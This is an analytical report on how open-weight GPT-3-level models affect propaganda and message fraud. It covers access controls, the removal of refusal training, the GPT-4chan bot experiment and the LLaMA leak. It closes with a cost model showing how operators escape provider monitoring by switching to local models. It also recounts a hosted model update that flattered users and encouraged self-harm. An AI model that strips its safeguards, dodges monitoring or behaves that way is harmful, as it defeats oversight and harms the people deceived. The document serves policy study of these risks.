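# Open-weight language models at GPT-3 level and their effect on influence operations and fraud

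## Open weights, access controls and GPT-3-level models

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep them on their own servers and offer access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. As De Gregorio explains in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), "open source" also requires the training data and code, and most open-weight models do not meet that standard.

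In 2020 the American company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which wrote fluent short texts on request. People could use it only through OpenAI's servers, but models at least as good now run on home computers. Since the beginning, researchers have worried about two kinds of abuse, influence operations and fraud by message. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion by people who hide who they are. Fraud by message includes phishing, where the sender poses as someone trusted to obtain passwords, data or money, and business email compromise, where a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier by email to get a firm to pay the wrong account. Both kinds of abuse need a steady supply of text, so a model that can produce it with nobody watching seems useful to the people behind them. How useful it is depends on how well the provider's controls prevented abuse and how much of the work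 is writing, both of which are easy to overestimate.

### Hosted and local models

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can check and record how people use it. Someone who wants an email chasing an unpaid invoice first opens an account and perhaps enters a card number. A filter may check the request before it reaches the model. The model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests, then writes the email or declines, and a second filter may check the answer. The provider keeps a log, which staff or software can search for patterns, such as one account producing four hundred invoice reminders in the names of four hundred firms.

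The provider's next options are fairly blunt. It can limit how many requests an account makes or block the user outright, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Release*. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds tightening the filters and shutting the model down for everybody. These access controls are imperfect, since cleverly worded requests can draw harmful text out of hosted models too, and a banned customer can try again under another name.

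A user can download an open-weight model and run it locally, on hardware they own or rent, without an account with the developer. The file for gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, contains 20.9 billion parameters and takes up less than 14 gigabytes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), 16 gigabytes of memory is enough to run it. No separate filter runs unless the user installs one, and the user can switch off any filter the developer supplied with the weights. Any logs are stored on the user's own disk. The developer cannot ban the user from running the model, and only the speed of the machine limits the number of requests.

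Refusal training is the only control that stays in place when a model is downloaded, because it is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can undo it cheaply, according to experiments reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an international panel of experts, notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do so. However, one skilled person can share the altered model with everyone else. Such "uncensored" models seldom or never refuse requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of text models altered to disable their safeguards in the thousands.

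Model refusals do little to prevent a good deal of fraud. An invoice reminder is ordinary text, so a model has no grounds to refuse to write it. The crime lies in who sends it and which account number it lists. A hosted provider could only catch the sender through account records and usage logs, which the provider doesn't have when the model runs locally.

When users rent hardware to run an open-weight model, the rental company gains some of the control that the developer gave up. It has a record of the customer and can switch off the machine, even if it never reads the text. Most users of very large models have to rent. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the user's own premises required at least eight specialised processors, at a cost of $200,000 or more. Price therefore acts as a kind of access control for very large models, but not for models at the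 level of GPT-3.

### What the provider loses

People often say that a developer "loses control" of a model by publishing its weights. That phrase covers three losses, which don't always occur together.

The provider of a local model does not know who uses it or for what, and De Gregorio adds that investigators then struggle to trace an attack back to any particular model. OpenAI can report that a propaganda network used ChatGPT because it has the network's requests on file, but nobody has such records for local models. The public record therefore over-represents hosted models, whichever kind propagandists and fraudsters prefer, and a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that local misuse is rare.

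A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to stop people from misusing it. Even if a newspaper exposed an influence network and proved which open-weight model wrote the network's articles, the developer would have no account to close.

Developers can recall a hosted model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, as it had acknowledged in advance in the model card. A developer can take down the official page, which makes a model harder to find, and can publish a corrected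 version, but fraudsters have no reason to install it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to withdraw all existing copies or make sure they receive safety updates.

Developers can no longer control access to GPT-3-level models whose weights they have released. A copy from 2023 writes as well today as it did then, and any new rule about releases can only affect models that are not yet public.

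### What "GPT-3-level" means

Brown, Mann and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and described them in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest. A GPT-3-level model is one that writes fluent short texts and follows simple instructions about as well as that largest model did between 2020 and 2022.

The usual test of whether a model is at GPT-3 level is the exam that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options each. The largest GPT-3 model got 43.9% right. Guessing yields 25%, people recruited online without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA passed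 GPT-3 in 2023 with 46.9%, as Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023), and gpt-oss-20b scores 85.3%. The comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 somewhat favors the newer model, because it reasons at length before it answers and GPT-3 did not, but the gap is far too wide for this to matter much.

Exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model can write propaganda, however. In a more relevant test, Brown and colleagues gave their models the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories, had them write articles of about 200 words, and asked some 80 Americans per model to tell these from the human-written originals. Readers judged correctly 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. For the largest GPT-3 the figure was 52%, where chance is 50%, and it was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 26% on the exam,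 barely better than guessing, yet readers spotted its articles only 55% of the time. Writing passable short prose seems to take a much smaller model than answering exam questions does, so small models may not be harmless. The test did not measure whether readers believed the articles or would have read them to the end.

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest early study of what such a model could do for a propagandist. Its researchers tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The model excelled at writing varied short posts on a given theme with little human help. It did well at expanding a headline into a story, and reasonably well at rewriting news articles from a new point of view, though that trial was small. For messages aimed at particular groups or meant to change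 minds on a policy, the researchers wrote the instructions and picked the best of the model's results. A model with these skills could also readily write plausible emails.

GPT-3's weaknesses are clearer in longer texts. Brown and colleagues report that it repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence over long passages. The article that readers in their test most easily identified as machine-written, about an actor's clothes at an awards ceremony, keeps returning to the same remark. GPT-3 therefore could not produce a long argument without heavy editing.

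GPT-3 was unreliable on facts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that its confidence in its answers differed from its actual accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. CSET judged that similar flaws, such as a lack of narrative focus and a drift towards extreme views, matter less in disinformation than in other uses. Factual errors probably matter more in fraud, because an email that gets the supplier's name wrong is unlikely to deceive the recipient.

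Sustained dialogue was even harder because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 word fragments at once, or roughly 1,400 words, including its own reply. A romance scam that runs for weeks would exceed that limit many times over, and the operator would have to keep re-entering what the model had already written to the victim.

### The stages of an influence operation and of a fraud

Writing the text is only one part of an influence operation. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four conditions for using a language model for propaganda: someone must have built the model, the propagandist must have access to it, there must be a way to distribute the text, and the text must affect its readers. Once a model's weights are openly released, propagandists have permanent access to it. The remaining conditions can be broken down into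 smaller steps. Fraud follows much the same steps but ends in a payment.

| Stage | Influence operation | Fraud | Does a language model make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Posts, comments, articles | Emails, chat messages, false invoices | Yes, directly |
| Accounts or contact lists | Fake profiles, websites | Victims' addresses, a look-alike mailbox | Barely; it can fill in a profile |
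| Delivery | Getting past a platform's checks and in front of readers | Getting past spam filters | Somewhat, through varied wording |
| Belief | The reader accepts the message or passes it on | The victim trusts the sender | Possibly, through better language and tailoring |
| Payment | None | The victim pays, and the money moves on before a bank freezes it | No |

Brown and colleagues argued in 2020 that many harmful uses of text, including phishing, are limited by the need for people who can write well enough (the table's first row). Goldstein and colleagues raise further concerns, which appear in later rows. Investigators have often found propaganda networks because many accounts posted the same sentences, but a model can word every post differently. It can also help operators who barely know their targets' language or culture write to them. It might one day hold personal conversations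 with thousands of readers at once, which would be too expensive with hired writers.

Free machine-written text saves an operation only what it would have spent on writing, so if writing takes up a fifth of the budget, the saving is at most a fifth. The operator can spend the saving on more posts, but then needs more accounts to post them from. Text from a GPT-3-level model also wasn't quite free, because someone had to check it. Brown and colleagues observed that a bot that makes sense 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. They also monitored forums where fraudsters and propagandists trade methods, and found discussion of the previous model, GPT-2, but few experiments and no successful use.

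The effect on people's beliefs is the hardest to establish. After people in CSET's survey read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. But the survey showed them the messages directly, while a real operation has to pay for accounts and delivery, and often fails at both. Because the text blended in so well, CSET concluded that defenders should target the fake accounts and the rest of the distribution network rather than try to work out who or what wrote the words. Social networks, email services and banks can do this whether the text came from a hosted model, a local one or a person.

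### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what would have happened without it. If a copy shop opens in a town where most households already own a printer, and someone uses it to forge parking permits, only the permits the forger would not have printed at home count toward the shop's marginal risk.

The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that open releases should be judged this way, and the idea has since entered policy on releasing weights. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. A local model may save a great deal of labour for a fraudster who writes every email by hand, but very little for one who reuses an old template. When the alternative is a hosted model, the added risk depends on the provider's access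 controls. The local model adds almost nothing if the provider would never have noticed the fraud, but if the provider would have closed the account after the fortieth email, every email from the forty-first onwards counts towards the marginal risk.

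## How GPT-3's abilities reached home computers, 2019 to 2026

How much a local model helps a propagandist or fraudster depends on what else they could use at the time, and those alternatives changed almost every year after 2019. OpenAI tried to slow the spread of its text generators, first by releasing GPT-2 in stages over nine months, then by keeping GPT-3 on its own servers and vetting applicants. By March 2023, anyone with a decent laptop could run a model that scored higher than GPT-3 on most tests.

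### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), but at first published only the smallest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI held back the others because it was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

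Academic reaction was mostly hostile. Within days of GPT-2's announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that language researchers generally saw nothing special in the model and thought OpenAI was holding it back for publicity.

OpenAI and several outside partners spent the delay testing the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain from the last doubling in size, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish the largest model. A weakness of this marginal-risk argument is that it compares each release only with the one before, so a series of small increases in risk can each pass the test and still add up to a large one.

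A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies got GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of text from the largest version of GPT-2, but the company considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but little action. Solaiman and colleagues add that these people knew little about machine learning. Their interest had faded by May, which suggests that press coverage had caused it. OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" mostly concerns amateurs, because the researchers, as they admitted, could not see what well-funded groups were doing. They knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

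The delay could not have lasted much longer. Students at Brown University trained a model similar to GPT-2 and published it, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also copied GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked once the smaller model and its description were public, because a motivated group could rebuild the larger one.

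### GPT-3 behind a waiting list

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API, a programming interface through which customers sent text to the model and got a continuation back, but did not publish the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, only larger companies could afford to run such a big model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do once a model was published. Because OpenAI listed revenue first, the length of the restriction is a poor guide to how dangerous it thought GPT-3 was.

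Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by that September. Launching a product required a second review, in which staff asked who would use the product, how open-ended it was and how the applicant would deal with misuse. Reviewers worried most about tools that let strangers generate unlimited text on any subject. OpenAI said it would cut off customers for spam, harassment, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

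OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021, seventeen months after the launch. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards made this possible, including a free content filter and versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions more reliably. Its rules still banned political campaigning, unsolicited bulk messages and attempts to defraud people.

Because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could also see what people used it for. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and was surprised by how varied the abuse was, from advertising for dubious medical products to racist role-play. It had also limited the length of the model's answers, because past propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot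 study found that these limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. If so, restricting large models is less likely to contain the problem, because small models write short posts better than long articles.

The count includes only people OpenAI caught, so it probably under-represents skilled operators. OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The companies could not have done this if the models' weights had been public. But the hackers could still switch to another developer's model after losing their OpenAI accounts.

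### The open copies

Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, co-founded a volunteer research group called EleutherAI in 2020 to build an open GPT-3. In June 2021, five months before OpenAI ended its waiting list, the group published GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

GPT-J's developers claimed that it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of eight sizes OpenAI had trained, though people often describe it as an open equivalent of GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 was almost thirty times as big as GPT-J, but the difference mattered less for propaganda than those sizes suggest. In Brown and colleagues' test with news articles, readers correctly judged whether a person or the model had written an article 60% of the time for the 6.7-billion version and 52% for the largest. A model of GPT-J's class could already write a short article that fooled a good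 share of readers.

EleutherAI followed with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. It still scored well below the largest GPT-3 on the 57-subject exam, with 33.6% against 43.9%, according to Touvron and colleagues.

The first full-size copies of GPT-3 also came out in 2022. In May, Meta announced OPT, which went up to 175 billion parameters, and Meta's researchers reported that it performed about as well as GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest. In July, BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained in 46 human languages that anyone could download. Its licence prohibited users from spreading its text without saying that a machine wrote it, but propagandists would break this condition and BigScience had no means of enforcing it.

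OPT-175B and BLOOM were too large for a home computer, so they were not much use to someone working from home. Until early 2023, that person had to either run a weaker model on their own hardware or rent machines to run a full-size one.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, described an experiment with GPT-J, one of the weaker open models. He had fine-tuned it on about 134.5 million posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for racist abuse. He then let bots running the new model, which he called GPT-4chan, post there without telling the board's users. By his account the bots made 15,000 posts in one day, more than a tenth of everything posted on the board that day, and over 30,000 in total.

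Some users noticed one of the bots. It posted through a connection in the Seychelles, and because the board shows a flag for each poster's country, readers saw the same unusual flag in discussion after discussion, at all hours. Some of its replies were also blank. Other users argued that the writer must be human, or a team of humans, because the posts read like everyone else's. The connection and posting pattern revealed the bot more than its prose did, which fits CSET's advice to look for fake accounts rather than machine-written words.

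The dispute afterwards was mostly about ethics. More than 300 researchers signed a letter condemning Kilcher's decision to release the bots. They accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as detecting it, but saw none for posting the results. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people, possibly including teenagers, without their consent. Kilcher called the project a prank. He said that 4chan's users read such language every day and that nobody had shown any harm.

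Kilcher was probably right that the bots made little difference on that board, and for the same reasons the episode proves little about influence operations elsewhere. 4chan does not require accounts, so the bots did not have to set them up, which is the stage at which most networks spend money and get caught. The bots also imitated the board's users and did not try to persuade them of anything new.

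The episode is better evidence about oversight. Under its rules, OpenAI would have cut off Kilcher's access to GPT-3, but EleutherAI could not stop him from using GPT-J because he had his own copy. Hugging Face, the website where he had shared the fine-tuned model, blocked further downloads after more than a thousand people had downloaded it. The following year, a criminal reportedly built a chatbot called WormGPT on GPT-J.

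### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion version outperforms GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although it is less than a tenth of the size. Of the seven common-sense tests for which their paper lists a GPT-3 score, LLaMA-13B scored higher on five and slightly lower on two. It also scored higher on a 57-subject exam. This is in large part because Meta trained it for longer, on about a trillion word fragments compared with GPT-3's 300 billion.

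That comparison used the original GPT-3 from 2020, and OpenAI was selling a better model by the time of the comparison. The consultancy SemiAnalysis combined four harder tests into one score, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7 and Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open model of July 2023, got only 39.9. By that measure, no open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, and the first to do so had 405 billion parameters. So open models reached GPT-3 level in early 2023 on short texts and exam questions, but they did not match ChatGPT that year.

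Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, and copies spread. Meta had some of them taken down, with little effect. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company to ask how it had weighed the risk of spam, fraud and harassment before releasing the model.

Two further steps in March 2023 made the leaked files useful to ordinary people. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. A Stanford University team then trained the smallest version to follow instructions, which the original did badly because Meta had trained it only to continue text. The team used 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's hosted models and spent less than $600. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights secret, but its customers could collect the model's answers and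 train another model on them.

The leak made a model of this class available to the public only a few months early. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone who accepted its licence, and the French company Mistral released its 7-billion-parameter model in September (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). After that, no one needed leaked files to run a comparable model. CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network, later used versions of Llama 3.

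### Fitting a model into memory

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights therefore need about 350 gigabytes, which would require fifteen gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

Users can shrink a model by rounding its weights, a technique known as quantisation. Rounding 16-bit weights to four bits, which leaves sixteen possible values for each, cuts the model to a quarter of its size and makes it slightly worse.

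| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 350 GB | 87.5 GB |
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |

Between the first cell and the last, the memory requirement falls by a factor of almost 88. Having fewer parameters reduces it by a factor of 22, and rounding them reduces it by a further factor of four. With rounding alone, GPT-3 would still need 87.5 gigabytes, more than any consumer graphics card holds.

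In practice a model needs somewhat more memory than the table suggests. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI calculated how large a model fits on one graphics card. It counted 0.54 bytes per parameter for a four-bit model, because the rounded files contain some extra data, plus about 7 gigabytes for the model's intermediate results for a text of 8,000 word fragments and about 2 for the software. By this calculation a 24-gigabyte card can hold a model with 27 billion parameters (14.6 + 7.1 + 2.1 = 23.8 gigabytes), and a 32-gigabyte card, which cost under $2,500, can hold one with about 40 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model fits easily on either card, along with a scammer's entire correspondence with a victim if it is not too long.

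### How far open models trail hosted ones

The lag between open models and the best hosted models no longer matters for a capability that open models reached in 2023. It still indicates how soon newer abilities, such as holding a convincing conversation for weeks, will arrive on machines that nobody monitors.

Most researchers measure the lag as the time from when a hosted model first reaches some score to when an open-weight model does. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 matched it on several tests on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

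Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ mainly because they rely on different tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at how long a task models can complete, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at hacking and computer security. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index designed for comparisons over time. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

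| Source | Models or tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Open models that fit on one consumer graphics card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models of any size | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models of any size | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public questions | 4 to 6 months |
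| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 3 months |

The difference between results on public and secret test questions is the most informative. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better than they are. The same analysis suggests, as speculation, that the gap is even wider in real work. Companies that run secret tests tend to use outside hosting firms for open models, though, and faulty set-ups there could make the models look worse. The lag is probably closer to six months to a year than to three months. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, puts it at 6 to 18 months throughout.

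The gap was smallest when DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since. A model's measured lag also depends on the date, because it keeps increasing until a better open model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its Chinese developer published the weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

The best open models are also far too big for a home computer. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, has 1.1 trillion parameters and would fill about 550 gigabytes even at four bits each. The first row of the table applies to a fraudster with a gaming computer, and Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in that row ranges from 6.3 months on a composite index to 12.4 months on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better. The votes are probably the best measure of writing ability, so the lag on home hardware is closer to a year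 for propaganda and scams.

### Smaller and cheaper

Home models keep improving because developers get more out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this as "capability density". They estimate how many parameters a standard reference model would need to match a given model's scores, and divide by the number it really has. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion reference has a density of 3. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density ρ at time t, in days, follows

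$$\ln \rho = At + B, \quad A \approx 0.007$$

so it doubles every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. One of their examples is a 2.4-billion-parameter model of February 2024 that equalled Mistral's 7-billion model of the previous September.

Progress was slower before 2023. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to LLaMA-13B in February 2023, the model size needed for similar results fell by a factor of 13.5, halving about every nine months. Projecting the newer rate forward also gives odd results. At that rate, a model with 84 million parameters, smaller than the smallest GPT-2, should have matched LLaMA-13B two years after its release. The law fits a short period and five benchmarks, so it would be unwise to extend it much further.

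Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score also fell, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and October 2025. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. GPT-3-level text belongs in the lowest group or below it, so its price, already very low, is now falling slowly.

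The big price drop came earlier. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the price of GPT-3.5-level output fell by a factor of 267 between January 2023 and late 2024. A factor of ten of that came in March 2023, when OpenAI priced GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of the price of its best GPT-3 model (Willison, *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, 2023). LLaMA leaked the same month, so hosted and local text became cheap at almost the same time. After that, a propagandist who switched to a local model had less to gain in money than in privacy.

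### What small models still don't know

Density has improved for some abilities and not for others. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) separates skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, from facts. A skill is a general procedure that a better-trained model can store in fewer parameters, but a fact, such as the year a museum opened, needs space of its own. Storing a year that could fall anywhere between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, however well the model is trained.

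Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. If recall of facts followed the densing law, models of a given size should have gained 1.29 percentage points a month. The gain across 100 open models was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. So an 8-billion-parameter model from 2026 correctly answers roughly as many questions about obscure facts as one of the same size from 2023, even though it is much better at reasoning and writing.

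Small models' limited factual knowledge hardly matters for most propaganda. Someone who wants a news story rewritten with a hostile slant pastes in the story, which supplies the facts, and a fifty-word comment about a politician needs few facts. Li also counts command of language among the abilities that can be compressed into smaller models, so their prose should keep improving.

Facts matter more in fraud, but the important ones aren't in any model's weights. A fake invoice needs the name of the victim's supplier, the amount of the last order and perhaps the first name of the person in accounts. The fraudster has to find these out and give them to the model, and a small model can copy them into an email as well as a large one.

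A small model's limited knowledge should show most in long conversations on unpredictable subjects. A romance scammer who claims to have grown up in Aberdeen may be asked about its schools and pubs, and a small model is more likely to invent the answers. A foreign operator posing as a resident of a town has the same problem if someone mentions local news, such as the council closing the swimming pool. Both can look up the answer or connect the model to a search engine, which takes some time and extra set-up. The limit is therefore a nuisance for patient impostors, but it hardly affects people who send bulk messages.

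## A cost model of monitored and open models for propaganda

By the middle of 2023 a propagandist could use a good hosted model and risk a ban, or download a slightly worse one and use it without the developer's knowledge. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023), a researcher at CSET, estimated the cost of each option. The paper examines how much a language model saves a propagandist compared with hired writers, and how much of that saving a provider can eliminate by monitoring its customers. The amount a provider can eliminate changes greatly once a comparable open-weight model exists.

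The calculation covers short social media posts of about 40 tokens (word fragments) each. It counts only the cost of producing the text and leaves out fake accounts, delivery and readers' reactions.

### Wages, checking and bans

A team that writes by hand pays each writer an hourly wage, w, for L posts an hour. One post therefore costs w/L.

When a model writes the posts, someone still has to instruct it, read its outputs and decide what to publish. Musser assumes that a person can generate and check outputs α times as fast as they could write posts, so each output costs w/(αL) in labour. Running the model adds an inference cost, IC, per output. Only a proportion p of the outputs is usable, sometimes after light editing, so the operator pays for 1/p outputs per published post.

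An operator using a hosted model also risks a ban. The provider detects the misuse with probability λ per output, including outputs the operator discards, because the provider has seen those too. Each detection carries a penalty P, mostly the time it takes to set up a new account, after which the operator resumes work. An operator using an open model can ignore λ and P, but may incur a fixed cost, FC, to get the model ready.

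Let p₁ be the usable share for the hosted model and p₂ the share for the open one. The expected costs of n posts are then

$$C_{\text{hand}} = n\,\frac{w}{L}$$

$$C_{\text{hosted}} = \frac{n}{p_1}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC + \lambda P\right)$$

$$C_{\text{open}} = \frac{n}{p_2}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right) + FC$$

and the operator picks the cheapest. Nobody publishes the accounts of a propaganda office, so Musser gave five of the terms a range and drew 10,000 random combinations from those ranges.

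| Term | Meaning | Range | Midpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 | Press reports on Russian operations |
| L | Posts written by hand per hour | 5 to 25 | 15 | The same reports |
| α | Speed of checking relative to writing | 2 to 10 | 6 | Studies of programmers |
| IC | Running cost per output | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 | Prices of hosted models in 2023 |
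| P | Cost of one detection | 0.5 to 2 hours' pay | $6.84 | A guess, "perhaps generously" high |

The usable share and the detection rate have no range because Musser had no good estimate of either and instead calculated results for many values of both.

### Ten million posts

The paper's standard campaign is ten million posts, which is large but realistic. In the data Twitter released on state-linked networks for late 2018 to 2021, Musser counted about 17 million tweets each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, 15 million for Turkey and 5 million for Russia.

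At the midpoints, a post written by hand costs $5.47 / 15, or 36.5 cents, and the whole campaign costs about $3.65 million. With a hosted model, a worker processes 90 outputs an hour, so each output costs 6.1 cents in labour, and running the model adds a cent. If 75% of outputs are usable, each published post costs 7.1 / 0.75 = 9.4 cents and the campaign costs about $0.94 million, which saves the operator $2.7 million. Labour still makes up 86% of the cost, so the price of running the model hardly affects the result.

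Now suppose the provider starts to monitor, and no open model exists. A detection rate of 0.1% per output would cost the operator about $91,000 in bans over the campaign, and a rate of 1% about $912,000, a third of the saving. To remove the advantage entirely, the rate must satisfy

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{p_1 w}{L} - \frac{w}{\alpha L} - IC\right) \approx 3\%$$

At 3%, the provider closes the account after 34 outputs on average. By then the worker has spent 23 minutes checking outputs and has about 25 usable posts. Opening a new account takes another hour and a quarter, which brings the total to about an hour and 40 minutes, roughly the time it takes to write 25 posts by hand.

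A provider would struggle to detect that much. Each output looks like an ordinary post, and the provider would have to connect these posts to a campaign within a few dozen requests, then do so again for each new account. In CSET's *How much money could large language models save propagandists?*, a summary for policymakers, Musser uses a higher rate of 10%, which would wipe out the saving under almost any assumptions, but concedes that it would be extremely hard to achieve. If only hosted models existed, though, even a detection rate well below 3% would add significantly to the operator's costs.

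An open model changes the operator's fallback. Suppose that 70% of its outputs are usable, against 75% for the hosted model, and that it costs nothing to set up. The same campaign then costs $1.01 million, only $67,000 more than with the hosted model. The operator will put up with bans until they cost that much, and then leave. The detection rate at which this happens is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_2} \approx 0.07\%$$

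or one ban for every 1,350 outputs. Any detection beyond that rate costs the operator nothing, because the operator has gone. The most that monitoring can add to the cost of the campaign is therefore the difference between the two models:

$$n\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\left(\frac{1}{p_2} - \frac{1}{p_1}\right) \approx \$67{,}000$$

This last expression contains neither λ nor P. If a provider hires more investigators or makes new accounts harder to get, the propagandist will leave the monitored model sooner, but the limit stays at $67,000. Without the open model, the limit was $2.7 million, so a slightly worse alternative removes about 97.5% of what monitoring could have cost the propagandist.

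If the open model produces usable posts at least as often as the hosted one, the limit is zero. If the open model is useless, the operator has to go back to hiring writers, and the limit returns to the full $2.7 million. The value of access controls against propaganda therefore depends on how bad the open model is, which the provider doesn't control unless it also publishes open models.

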